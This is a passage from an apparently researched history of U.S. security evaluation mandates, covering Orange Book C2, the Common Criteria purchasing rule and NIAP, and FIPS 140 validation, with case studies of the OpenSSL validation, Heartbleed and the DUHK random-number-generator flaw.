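Mandatory access control was also difficult to use. An officer working at the Top Secret level could not reply to a Confidential message, because the rules blocked writing to lower levels. The officer had to start again in a lower-level session, even just to answer "yes". The Naval Research Laboratory studied military messaging and found that a system built on these rules was almost unusable, and hard to use securely. Lipner points out that this kind of email was about to become common.

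Designers could get around the problem by exempting certain programs, called trusted processes, from the rules. A trusted mail program could then send the officer's reply at the correct level. But the mathematical argument for the system's security held only if every program obeyed the rules, so someone had to examine each exempt program separately. According to Lipner, researchers found that systems were unusable without exemptions, even though the exemptions weakened the case for trusting those systems.

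Mandatory controls did suit some settings. Lipner cites informal reports that they were useful at the Air Force's data center in the Pentagon, where programmers with Secret clearances wrote models that analysts ran on Top Secret data. The two groups had fairly fixed jobs, and information mostly moved from Secret to Top Secret. Private companies had little work like this, and by 1990 it was clear that they did not need mandatory controls and would not use them.

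### Did the minimum become a maximum?

The deadline may also have discouraged vendors from going beyond C2. Once a company had a C2 rating, it could compete for most government business, and a higher rating would cost much more without opening many new sales. Parts of the rules weakened the incentive further. The Department of Defense set a date for C2 but let officials work out a separate timetable for each system that needed a higher class. In their joint bulletin, NIST and NSA told agencies that needed C2 to look first for a product rated exactly C2 and to consider higher-rated ones only afterwards, so a vendor with a B2 product got no credit for the extra assurance.

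The way the government paid for evaluations also favored the lower classes. Roger Schell, the Center's first deputy director, had wanted it to sponsor only evaluations for the highest classes and to recover the cost of C2 evaluations from vendors. But federal agencies had no easy way to charge vendors, so scarce evaluators continued to work on C2 products.

The timing makes it hard to blame the deadline for the original lack of demand. IBM built Secure Xenix before the policy existed but could not find a large enough market. Digital's cancellation came three years after the policy, so the company might have expected C2 products to absorb government spending, but Lipner attributes the decision simply to an insufficient market. He mostly describes the opposite influence, with the Center turning to C2 because so few products had reached the higher classes, and probably also because its leaders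 had come to accept the limits of mandatory controls.

The evaluation counts also fit poorly with the idea that vendors treated C2 as a maximum. After 1990 the Center completed 24 evaluations at B1 and 20 at C2. Lipner warns that repeated evaluations exaggerate the rise, but at least some vendors were willing to go one class above the minimum. Progress stopped short of B2, where the cost jumped, which suggests that vendors responded more to cost and demand than to the slogan. The deadline probably reinforced their caution, especially by drawing official attention away from the higher classes.

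### Bad criteria or weak support?

People who worked on the program disagree about why it fell short. Lipner thinks its costs outweighed its benefits. The features that C2 required are common today, but he leaves open whether the mandate was responsible. The government bought too little software to change how companies built it, and neither agencies nor businesses valued many of the specific changes the government asked for. Researchers and vendors spent years on mandatory access control, formal models and documents written only for evaluators. Lipner considers most of that work unproductive.

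Schaefer, who helped write the criteria, has more faith in them and blames much of the failure on slow evaluations, unpredictable costs and a shortage of experts. There was also resistance within the government. Before the Orange Book became a Defense Department standard, more than one agency wanted to make it optional, arguing that nobody had validated a threat to computer security. Schaefer thought that the commercial systems of the early 2000s were worse than C2 and that almost nothing on the market protected as well as the old B2 Multics.

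Smith also regrets the loss of high assurance and suggests that the NSA abandoned formal methods in favor of SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for the Linux operating system. All three writers had a stake in the outcome. Lipner worked for the company that cancelled its secure virtual machine monitor, Schaefer had been the Center's chief scientist, and Smith had worked on high-assurance systems.

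Stricter enforcement might have brought C2 features into use sooner, particularly in 1992, when vendors had few rated products to offer. It would probably have done less to increase the use of systems rated B2 and above. Agencies would have had to accept systems that cost more, ran fewer programs and made ordinary work harder, and officials could have responded by making more exceptions. Faster evaluations would have helped vendors, but would not have made these systems easier to use for everyday tasks such as sending email.

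There is also little evidence that C2 products resisted attack better than others. Lipner writes that by the late 1990s independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial software, and that evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones. Lipner bases this on general experience with the Orange Book and its successor, and gives no figures. The result is unsurprising, though, because the C2 rating rested mainly on functional tests.

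The Center evaluated only American vendors' products. Other countries set up their own schemes in response, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic might need to have the same system evaluated twice. Governments began to negotiate a common set of criteria in the early 1990s. In October 1999, NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* restated the C2 requirements in the terms of the new Common Criteria and replaced the C2 class in evaluations.

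## The Common Criteria purchasing rule, 1999 to 2014

The Common Criteria gave vendors one set of criteria to meet instead of a different set in each region. The United States paired them with a stricter purchasing rule. From July 2002, agencies could buy security products for national security systems only if the products had passed an evaluation.

### Choosing what to test

Each Orange Book class combined a list of features with a fixed amount of evidence. The Common Criteria separated the two. Specification writers can choose security functions, such as auditing and access control, from a catalog. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, determine how thoroughly a laboratory examines those functions. This arrangement was close to the menu that Roger Schell had argued against while he and his colleagues were drafting the Orange Book.

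The table follows the summary in GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme.

| Level | What the laboratory examines | Search for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functions, tested against a specification; user guidance | None |
| EAL2 | The product's structure as well | Basic check |
| EAL3 | Development methods; a sample of the vendor's test results | Evidence that the vendor looked for obvious weaknesses |
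| EAL4 | Development methods and design | Independent search for obvious weaknesses |
| EAL5 | A design written in a structured notation | Product must resist moderately capable attackers |
| EAL6 | A structured design that has passed verification | Product must resist highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | A mathematically specified design; all the vendor's test results | Same as EAL6 |

Customers could write a protection profile, which set out requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. The vendor wrote a security target, which listed its claims about what the product did, the product's intended setting and the assurance level the vendor wanted. The Common Criteria did not require a security target to follow a protection profile. Without a profile, the vendor decided what the laboratory would test.

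Officials warned buyers from the start that a certificate confirmed only what the vendor had claimed. A government memorandum, reprinted in Roback's *Guidelines to Federal Organizations on Security Assurance and Acquisition/Use of Tested/Evaluated Products* (2000), gave the example of a product protected by a two-character password. If the vendor claimed only that, and the laboratory confirmed it, the product would earn a certificate signed by NIST and the NSA, even though neither agency considered such a password adequate. Officials therefore told buyers to read the security target carefully.

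### Vendors hire the laboratories

NIST and the NSA formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to run the American scheme. The NSA then stopped evaluating commercial products itself, except for extra work above EAL4. It expected commercial laboratories to keep up better with the growing number of products.

A vendor chose an accredited laboratory, one of ten by 2006, and negotiated a price. NIAP assigned a validator to monitor the work, reviewed the laboratory's report and issued the certificate. The United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain signed an agreement in 1998 to accept one another's certificates up to EAL4. By 2006 the agreement had 22 members, so a vendor could sell in all of them after a single evaluation.

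Ross Anderson objected in 2001 that the agencies relying on an evaluation no longer paid for it, so vendors could shop around for a lenient laboratory. A laboratory known for strictness may lose business. FedRAMP's assessors later worked under a similar arrangement.

Some evidence suggests that the rules left room for this. In an Institute for Defense Analyses study, *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) found that a laboratory could write the documents a vendor had to submit and then evaluate the same product, provided that it kept the two jobs separate. They considered this open to abuse. Eleven of the people they interviewed thought laboratories should not do both jobs, while ten thought that separating them was enough. The study is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show how often laboratories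 were lenient.

As safeguards, NIST's accreditation program reviewed laboratories every year, and NIAP could reject their findings. But the number of validators was falling as the work grew. GAO reported that NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005 and that replacements took one to two years to train. The number of products under evaluation had risen from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

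Letting vendors choose their own claims was probably a bigger problem than letting them choose the laboratory, because even the strictest laboratory would have had to certify the two-character password.

### What the rule required

The committee that set security policy for national security systems issued the purchasing rule, NSTISSP No. 11, in January 2000. It covered commercial products that provide security, such as firewalls, or have security features, such as operating systems. From January 2001 agencies had to give preference to evaluated products, and from July 2002 they could buy only those. A product could qualify through NIAP, another country's Common Criteria scheme, or validation under FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules.

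Unlike the C2 deadline, this was strictly a purchasing mandate, because it required products to be evaluated and not just to have certain features. It also took the power to grant waivers away from agencies. An agency had to send its reasons to the director of the NSA, who made a recommendation to the committee, and the committee decided each case. The committee's chairman could approve a waiver alone if an operation was urgent or American lives might be at risk. Products bought before the deadlines were exempt. A 2003 revision also let agencies defer compliance when evaluated products did not meet their needs or lacked the latest technology.

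The rule had several gaps. The committee's public summary set no minimum assurance level, so a product evaluated at EAL1 could apparently satisfy the rule. According to Larsen and colleagues, products still under evaluation also qualified, although some might never earn a certificate. Web browsers and word processors usually fell outside the rule because officials did not class them as security products, even though attackers could use flaws in them to break into a system. The Defense Department closed one gap for its own purchases by requiring security targets to follow an NSA-approved protection profile where one existed.

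Agencies could choose whether to apply the rule to their other systems. Roback, writing for NIST, advised them to give "substantial consideration" to evaluated products but warned that buying a product just because it had a certificate might be neither useful nor cost-effective.

### Two official reviews

In 2003 the White House's *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* ordered a review of how well NIAP was dealing with security flaws in commercial software. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security assigned it to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the government. Eleven analysts worked in three teams. One read more than 100 policy documents, another examined how evaluations worked in practice, and the third collected opinions through 45 interviews, a public forum and a call for comments. The interviewees were not a random sample,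 and two of the analysts were also validators for the scheme.

GAO did its own review between May 2005 and February 2006. Its auditors surveyed 24 large federal agencies and met with vendors, laboratories and officials. They checked the documents agencies supplied but did not independently verify the survey answers.

Both reviews found that evaluation was slow and expensive. Larsen and colleagues put the typical cost at $100,000 or more, plus the vendor's internal costs, which kept out many small companies and open-source projects. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Evaluations then often overran, usually because the product did not do what the vendor had claimed or the documents were inadequate.

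The supply of products still grew much faster than it had under the Orange Book. NIAP's list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, whereas the Orange Book program completed 76 evaluations in total. The timing suggests the purchasing rule helped, though access to 21 other countries also gave vendors a reason to get certified.

Of the 24 agencies in GAO's survey, 18 had bought evaluated products, and 15 of those reported some benefit. Eleven said the list of evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy. But ten said the products on it were not the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed. Ten agencies had bought evaluated products for systems the rule did not cover.

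Buyers also had trouble understanding what a certificate meant. Thirty-one interviewees in the Institute's study said that few people had the specialist knowledge needed to interpret an evaluation. Many Defense Department buyers treated the certificate as a requirement to meet, whether or not the product suited their purpose. Some vendors had their products evaluated in unusual configurations, which revealed little about how they would perform in an ordinary office.

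### Did evaluation reduce flaws?

NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes each on average. One laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products, which could also have benefited private customers.

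But nobody knew how many flaws remained. NIAP had not collected data on what the laboratories found, partly because the laboratories had nondisclosure agreements with vendors. GAO therefore concluded that the program could not demonstrate its effectiveness, and recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures. The Defense Department agreed and said NIAP had begun looking into possible measures.

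A vendor could also pass without fixing a flaw. If a feature failed, the vendor could remove it from the evaluation and still sell the product with that feature. Larsen and colleagues reported that vendors usually found it easier to reduce their claims than to change the product. Protection profiles were the main safeguard against this, because a vendor that dropped a claim required by a profile could no longer say that its product conformed to it. The NSA had written about 70 profiles for military needs, but very few existed for civilian agencies or businesses.

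The study also criticized how evaluators spent their time. Most security vulnerabilities came from a small set of common programming mistakes, many of which automated tools could detect. Yet the Common Criteria did not require evaluators to use such tools at any level, and up to EAL3 evaluators did not receive the source code. They also had no standard set of attacks to try on a firewall or an operating system. They concentrated instead on requirements and design documents, which vendors or their consultants often wrote after the product was finished. The study described this as close to judging "the quality of documentation instead of the quality of the product". Vendors had made much the same complaint about the Orange Book.

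Officials had considered examining source code but thought it impractical. According to the memorandum that Roback reprinted, firewall vendors would not pay for a complete review of their code, and a new version would probably come out before the review was finished. This is a reasonable objection to reading all the code by hand, but a less convincing one to using automated tools.

Larsen and colleagues set out six options, from abolishing NIAP to replacing it with a new approach. Without NIAP, the officials who approved each government system would have had to examine the same products repeatedly. Larsen and colleagues found no alternative that was clearly better, so they recommended at least giving NIAP enough money to do what its founders had intended. They also wanted more protection profiles, and attack testing at the lower assurance levels. They would consider extending the mandate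 to all federal agencies only after these improvements. GAO warned that an extension could worsen the shortage of validators.

Outside critics were harsher. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection but "not cost-effective". An expert interviewed in Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) said that agencies had found the purchasing rule fairly easy to evade. Vendors also had little reason to seek a higher assurance level than their competitors, and the cheapest evaluation might be enough to make a sale.

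### The end of broad evaluations

Some of the national schemes began to doubt their methods as early as 2005, according to Lipner. He cites a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's international conference for the finding that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The members eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit.

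In March 2014 the American scheme applied this conclusion to operating systems, the main subject of government evaluation since the Orange Book. It announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. From then on, laboratories would run only tightly defined tests of specific features.

Lipner does not directly compare evaluated and unevaluated products. He also had a stake in the question, because he had spent years leading Microsoft's in-house program for writing secure software, an alternative to outside evaluation. The members' conclusion is more credible because they were criticizing their own work, although the program had struggled to find enough validators and may also have welcomed a cheaper method.

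### Narrower tests

Under the new approach, a protection profile for each type of technology specifies the security features and the tests for them. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015), for example, includes requirements for cryptography and the protection of user data. A vendor can no longer get a certificate for a two-character password if the profile requires a stronger one. Fixed tests should also make results easier to compare and give laboratories less room to be lenient, which partly addresses Anderson's objection.

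The drawback is that a certificate now covers less. Laboratories check that particular features work correctly, which reveals little about programming mistakes elsewhere in the product. The Orange Book had called for evaluators to establish whether an attacker could get around a system's protections, and the higher Common Criteria levels had kept that aim. Under the narrower tests, evaluators largely no longer attempt this for ordinary commercial products, on the grounds that the earlier evaluations had not achieved it either.

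The purchasing rule outlasted the broad evaluations. The committee revised it in June 2013 as CNSS Policy 11. Vendors still take their products to commercial laboratories, according to NSA (2023), but the laboratories now test them against requirements specific to each technology. Products that pass go on a list of those approved for the Defense Department, the State Department and other users of national security systems. NIAP has continued to update the requirements, most recently for operating systems in its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2025).

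## How FIPS 140 made tested cryptography a condition of sale

Cryptography had its own purchasing mandate, FIPS 140, whose tests were narrow from the start. This Federal Information Processing Standard covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data or makes digital signatures. When a federal agency decides that sensitive unclassified data needs cryptographic protection, it must use a validated module, meaning one that an accredited laboratory has tested and the government has then certified.

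### From an equipment rule to a validation program

FIPS 140 began in 1982, when the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, set minimum requirements for telecommunications equipment that used the Data Encryption Standard, then the government's encryption algorithm. According to NIST's bulletin for agencies, *FIPS 140-1* (1995), NIST took over these requirements in 1988, renamed them FIPS 140 and organized a committee from government and industry to rewrite them. The Commerce Department approved the new version, FIPS 140-1, in January 1994.

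The committee had ordinary attackers in mind. NIST's standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (1994), lists hackers, organized crime and economic competitors, and its main stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

The 1994 standard required agencies to buy tested modules only after there was a program to test them. Until then, they could accept a manufacturer's written statement that a module complied. NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment opened a joint validation program in July 1995. After January 1996 agencies were to buy only modules that had passed or were already at a laboratory, and after January 1997 only those that had passed. The standard set these deadlines relative to the program's opening, so a delay would have pushed them back too. The C2 deadline, by contrast, had been a fixed date, and few rated products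 existed when it arrived.

FIPS 140-2 replaced the first version in 2001, with clearer wording and much the same structure. Its successor took far longer because NIST and industry did not agree on a way forward until 2012, when a revised international standard based on earlier versions of FIPS 140 came out. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) announced that FIPS 140-3 would adopt this standard because companies now built and sold commercial cryptography worldwide. Of the 17 organizations and individuals who had commented on the proposal, eleven supported it and one opposed it. Seven worried that researchers and small organizations would have to pay to read the international standard, whereas FIPS 140-2 was free. NIST kept the power to substitute its own requirements.

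Laboratories could begin testing against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. Agencies could put modules validated under FIPS 140-2 into new systems until September 21, 2026, according to a schedule reposted by HCAI, California's health care data agency.

### No waivers and no partial credit

Agency heads could originally waive the standard if complying would harm an agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. They had to explain the decision in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify two committees of Congress and publish a notice, whereas the C2 policy had no such outside check.

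In May 2001, FIPS 140-2 repeated the waiver clause, which relied on a power to waive federal processing standards granted by the Computer Security Act of 1987. Congress repealed that power in November 2002 through the Federal Information Security Management Act, part of the Homeland Security Act, and did not restore it in a second version passed that December. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003, updated 2007) concludes that "no authority exists under current law to waive FIPS".

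NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext", meaning text that anyone can read, so an agency cannot argue that encryption without a certificate is better than none. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a page on the program's website, states that "if cryptography is required, then it must be validated." Calling the data plaintext is technically wrong, because an unvalidated product may encrypt it perfectly well, but the rule is effective in purchasing because an agency that has to encrypt its data cannot meet that requirement with an unvalidated product.

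A vendor's claim could have been enough under the C2 rules, but NIST told buyers to reject claims that a module followed the FIPS 140 standard, was about to enter testing or had passed an independent review. The module had to have a certificate number, and the version on sale had to match the one on the certificate.

After waivers ended, someone still had to check that agencies complied. NIST advised agencies buying modules built from open-source code to get a signed letter confirming that the vendor had built the module as the certificate specified. They could show the letter to GAO or their own inspector general in an audit. The standard did not cover national security systems, which had separate rules.

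### How a module earns a certificate

A vendor first draws the module boundary around the hardware or code that the validation will cover. If the cryptography is software, the processor that runs it counts as part of the module. Nothing outside the boundary is tested. The seller of a larger product that contains a validated module may advertise "FIPS 140-2 Inside" but may not call the product validated. NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly.

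The laboratory next tests the module's algorithms. A module must include at least one approved security function, such as an encryption algorithm. The laboratory sends the vendor a file of test data, the vendor runs the data through its own code, and the laboratory compares the output with the output of NIST's reference version. If the outputs differ, the vendor corrects the algorithm or the test setup and tries again.

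The module must also test itself every time it starts. HP's *FIPS self-tests*, a manual for network equipment, describes the usual method, a known-answer test. The device runs each algorithm on data whose correct output is known and compares the results. Other tests run during use, for example when the module calls its random number generator. If a test fails, the module must enter an error state in which it performs no cryptography and releases no data, according to the rule reproduced in *VE 09*, part of the browser maker Mozilla's paperwork for its own module.

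Further requirements cover a key from creation to destruction. The module must generate keys by an approved method, and keys sent electronically should enter and leave it encrypted. A key delivered by hand may enter unencrypted at the two lower security levels, but at the two higher levels it must be encrypted or split between two people so that neither part reveals anything about the whole.

The four levels differ most visibly in physical protection. This table gives the main differences NIST described for FIPS 140-1. The standard relied on Orange Book ratings for software running on shared computers.

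| Level | Physical protection | Check on the operator | Operating system for shared computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade equipment | None required | Not allowed; single-user computers only |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or pick-resistant locks | Confirms the operator's role | C2 or equivalent |
| 3 | Erases keys if someone forces a cover or door | Identifies the individual | B1 or equivalent |
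| 4 | Detects an attempt to break in from any direction and erases keys | Identifies the individual | B2 or equivalent |

FIPS 140-2 replaced the Orange Book classes with Common Criteria requirements.

A module gets a separate level in each of eleven areas. Its overall level is the lowest of these, according to training slides from a 2015 industry conference, ICMC (2015). For example, a certificate list on Cryptsoft's website shows that a network encryption device earned Level 3 in six areas, including key management, in December 2001 but only Level 2 overall. Buyers could see where the device was stronger, whereas the Orange Book's single scale had hidden such differences.

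NIST encouraged agencies to specify a security level for each area of the standard. It gave the example of an office that signs documents on a shared computer in a guarded building. The office might want Level 3 for key management but need only Level 1 for physical security, because guards already protect the machine.

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, as under the Common Criteria. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped design or that its owner developed, but it may write the vendor's documents and then test the module. Laboratories have little freedom in what they test, because a companion document lists, for each requirement, the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. "Every shall statement means you must do it," NIST's Annabelle Lee said in Route Fifty's *NIST updates standard for cryptography modules* (2000).

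When a module fails a test, the laboratory works with the vendor until it passes, and only then sends a report to the government. NIST and its Canadian partner review the report and question the laboratory, sometimes in several rounds. In 2007 this review took six to twelve weeks on top of the testing. NIST charged vendors a fee, and a higher one if its reviewers found a failure that the laboratory had missed, which gave vendors at least some reason to avoid a careless laboratory.

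Finally, NIST adds the module to a public list. In 2007 certificates did not expire, because any change to a module required revalidation and many software modules changed within three to nine months. The revalidation requirement later delayed some security fixes. NIST now moves certificates to a historical list after five years and can revoke them if it confirms that a module does not comply.

### Secure design inside the boundary

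Several of these rules put Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles in a form that a laboratory can check. Approved algorithms are public, so security depends on secret keys, in keeping with the principle of open design. Requiring a module to stop working after a failed self-test applies fail-safe defaults, and splitting a key between two people applies separation of privilege. Vendors must also define which roles may use which services, a step toward least privilege.

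FIPS 140 encourages simple designs without directly requiring them, because the vendor must describe every operating and error state of the module, which is easier if there are few. Complex modules also cost more to test, so vendors have a financial incentive to put less inside the module's boundary and separate cryptography from the rest of the product, which may stay as complicated as before.

Many modules can also run in a mode that uses unapproved algorithms, and federal users have to select the approved mode. A commenter on the draft of FIPS 140-3 proposed that validated modules have only the approved mode, so that users couldn't run the other one by mistake. NIST rejected the proposal, replying that vendors would be reluctant to make separate modules for the government, so agencies would have fewer to choose from and would pay more.

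### Faults found before sale

NIST asked the laboratories whether their tests had found flaws in modules that vendors had submitted as ready for market. The survey covered the first 164 modules and 332 algorithm implementations to be validated.

| Tested item | Number | Security flaws | Documentation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 164 | 80 (48.8%) | 158 (96.3%) |
| Algorithm implementations | 332 | 88 (26.5%) | 216 (65.1%) |

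Lee, who by then directed the program, told a conference in 2002 that the module flaws involved physical security, random number generation or key management, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). These flaws can be serious. If a random number generator is predictable, an attacker may be able to guess the keys it produces.

The laboratories were still finding many flaws in 2011. *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a NIST handout from that June, put the share of modules with security flaws at 61%. Tougher tests or inexperienced vendors could explain the increase, but it gives no sign that companies had learned to fix problems before submitting a module. NIST's figures for algorithms conflict. A companion handout gives 8%, which would be a large improvement, while another page gives 27%, almost the same as the early survey.

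NIST concluded that without its testing program the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This conclusion assumes vendors would not have found the flaws themselves. NIST also had an interest in promoting the program, and it did not report how serious the flaws were. Still, NIST's evidence was better than any the Common Criteria scheme could offer, since NIAP had not collected its laboratories' findings. Even if only a fraction of the flaws were serious, testing kept much faulty cryptography out of government offices.

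The figures cannot include flaws that the laboratories missed. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reported that researchers had found a way around the encryption on some USB drives that had already passed certification.

### The OpenSSL validation of 2012

OpenSSL is a free cryptographic library that many programs use to secure network connections. In *Case Study*, Wheeler (2013) followed one of OpenSSL's validations from start to finish for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had reviewed NIAP.

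OpenSSL's developers had already had trouble with validation. A military medical supply program chose OpenSSL in 2001 to avoid paying for a commercial product, and sponsored its validation. Earlier validations had mostly covered hardware and finished programs, while this one covered source code, and competing vendors challenged it. The validation program issued a certificate in January 2006 and withdrew it four days later. In March it issued another but listed the module as unavailable, which made the certificate useless. Agencies did not get a usable version until February 2007.

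By 2010 that version was badly out of date. Many agencies and companies wanted a new one validated, but each hoped someone else would pay. A commercial vendor can recover the cost of testing by raising its price, but OpenSSL was free. Wheeler calls the rule an unfunded mandate because it required validation but provided no money for it.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended the deadlock by agreeing to pay for validation on two platforms (combinations of operating system and processor). It had developed prototype Android software that used a recent version of OpenSSL, which could not go into long-term use without a validated module. Other organizations then offered money to add the platforms they needed. More than 12 sponsors eventually took part, including four government agencies. Steve Marquess, who coordinated the work, said that without DARPA it "would never have even started".

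The module contained only the most mature and important parts of OpenSSL and was about a sixth the size of the full library. Validation began in January 2011 and ended with certificate 1747 in June 2012, taking 18 months instead of the planned 12. Algorithms that the developers added late caused at least three months of the delay, even though writing the code took only a month. The delay held up a government deployment for at least one sponsor.

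The developers also had trouble finding out what the requirements meant. NIST published general guidance, but Wheeler found that many of its interpretations seemed confidential, which made time and cost harder to predict. Contracts and other paperwork took up three-quarters of Marquess's time.

Once the module had its certificate, sponsors could add platforms without repeating the whole process, and by August 2013 the certificate covered 63 platforms. Wheeler estimates that the validation directly affected millions of users, and cites reports that most FIPS validations at the time were based on OpenSSL. Agencies and companies that could never have agreed in advance to share the whole cost so ended up with a common tested module. The case is weaker evidence about security, because Wheeler mentions no flaw that the testing found.

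### Growth and spread

NIST numbers its certificates in order, so the latest number gives a rough running total. The 2023 figure comes from *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, a list by the testing laboratory atsec of its own work.

| Date | Certificates issued so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | About 197 | Cryptsoft |
| October 2002 | More than 260 | Route Fifty |
| February 2007 | About 733 | Wheeler |
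| June 2011 | 1,572 | NIST |
| June 2012 | About 1,747 | Wheeler |
| November 2023 | About 4,666 | atsec |

The totals include certificates that are no longer active, but one certificate can cover several modules. Those issued by June 2011 covered more than 3,450 modules from over 350 vendors. The Orange Book program had completed far fewer evaluations, although evaluating an operating system is a much bigger job than evaluating a cryptographic module.

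Canada helped run the program from the beginning but only recommended that its departments buy validated modules. Britain's government also accepted the certificates. Some Common Criteria protection profiles required validated modules, which led vendors in other countries to meet the standard. NIST (2019) still described validation as the way for vendors to sell to the American and Canadian governments.

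Other American rules then built on the standard. SafeLogic, which sells validated cryptography, lists FedRAMP (the federal review program for cloud services) and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors among those that adopted FIPS 140-2. The standard therefore affects any cloud company that wants federal customers, even one that has never sold an encryption product. The security company Thales notes that products with cryptography also need validation to join the Defense Department's list of approved network products.

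NIST reported that many private companies chose to require validated modules, though no law made them do so. The standard's drafters had considered commercial uses from the start, including million-dollar transfers of funds. It is harder to establish how far the standard spread among banks and hospitals. Encryption Consulting (2023), an advisory firm, tells companies moving to FIPS 140-3 to prioritize systems covered by the payment card industry's security rules. This suggests that payment companies take the standard seriously, but it doesn't show that card rules always require a certificate. In health care, HCAI reposted the federal rule, so at least one state agency handling health data paid attention to it.

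According to a blogger's notes from an industry panel, customers wanted FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates without really knowing what they meant (bubbva, 2018). A mandate can still work when customers don't understand the certificates, since vendors have to pass the tests either way, but such customers are unlikely to ask what lies outside the module boundary.

### Why cryptography suited a mandate

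Cryptography is unusually easy to test. NIST publishes the approved algorithms, and a given key and message usually have one correct result. Two laboratories should therefore reach the same verdict, without the disputes over wording that had slowed Orange Book evaluations. NIST also had authority over the algorithms and the tests, so it could keep them consistent.

A cryptographic module is small enough to separate from the rest of a product. A vendor can buy a validated module and build it into something else without repeating the tests, as long as it leaves the module unchanged. NIST pointed out in its 2011 handout that a few modules might end up inside hundreds of products. This spreads the cost of testing across those products. Vendors can also sell the same module to private customers, who then benefit when the laboratories catch faults.

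Some parts of a module are harder to judge. A laboratory can confirm that an algorithm turns a known key into the right output, but a randomly generated key has no right answer to compare it with. The tester has to examine how the module produced the key and whether an attacker could predict it. Agencies also wanted current products, but NIST acknowledges on the NCCoE project page *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* that testing and review often take longer than industry can accept.

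## What FIPS 140 validation missed and delayed, 2007 to 2026

A FIPS 140 certificate applies to one version of the code inside a module's boundary. But attackers can exploit flaws anywhere in a product, and developers often need to change code after a laboratory has tested it. Both problems affected OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library. Researchers also found serious weaknesses in validated products and in a random number generator that NIST had approved.

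### Heartbleed

OpenSSL's validated module does the encryption, while other parts of the library manage the connection between two computers. One of those parts handles heartbeats, short messages that a computer sends to check that the other is still there. The other computer replies with the same content. Each message includes its length, but OpenSSL 1.0.1 did not check that the length was correct, so an attacker could send a few bytes and claim to have sent thousands. The server then filled its reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to 64 kilobytes, as *Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) vulnerability overview* (2014) explains. That could include private keys, according to *VAR-201404-0592*, an entry in GCVE's public vulnerability database.

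OpenSSL's developers announced the bug, known as Heartbleed, in April 2014. It was outside the module boundary, so the certificate from 2012 remained valid. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation confirmed in a blog post, *OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug and FIPS* (2014), that the bug did not affect the module. Running OpenSSL in FIPS mode gave no protection, because a software module shares memory with the program that uses it. In *SafeLogic Responds to Heartbleed*, Potter (2014) told customers who had bought a different validated module that the bug had "no FIPS impact" but did have a security impact that they should take seriously.

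The laboratory had tested everything it was supposed to test. The purchasing rule left the code around the module, which was larger and changed more often, to other rules. Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016) reported that the federal government largely avoided serious consequences.

### DUHK: a secret key in the source code

The DUHK attack exploited a flaw inside validated products. It concerned ANSI X9.31, a method of generating random numbers that federal standards approved in one form or another from 1992 to 2016. The generator holds a secret key, which never changes, and a seed, which changes with every output. It works in three steps:

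1. Encrypt the current time with the key.
2. Combine the result with the seed and encrypt that. This is the random output.
3. Combine the output with the encrypted time and encrypt again. This is the next seed.

Anyone who knows the key can run these steps backwards. An attacker who has two consecutive outputs and knows roughly when the device produced them can try possible times until the two outputs are consistent, which reveals the seed. The attacker can then predict later outputs, including those the device uses as encryption keys. The cryptographer John Kelsey and colleagues pointed this out in 1998, but NIST's description of the generator called for a key without explaining how to create one.

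Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, read the security policies of 288 vendors with certificates for this generator. Each vendor must publish such a policy, which describes how its module handles keys. The researchers judged 149 vendors to be safe, and another 127 gave no information about the key. The remaining 12, with 40 product lines, described a key that was fixed in the product, which one policy called "hard-coded in the module".

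The researchers could examine the software of only one of the 12, the network equipment maker Fortinet. Two builds of version 4 of its operating system contained the same key, an example value that NIST had published for testing, although Fortinet had stated in its policy that the key was "generated external to the module". The researchers recovered the generator's state in under a second and then decrypted a private network connection within seconds. In April 2017 they scanned the Internet and found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices. Green (2017) called the vulnerability "fairly absurd" in the blog post *Attack of the week*.

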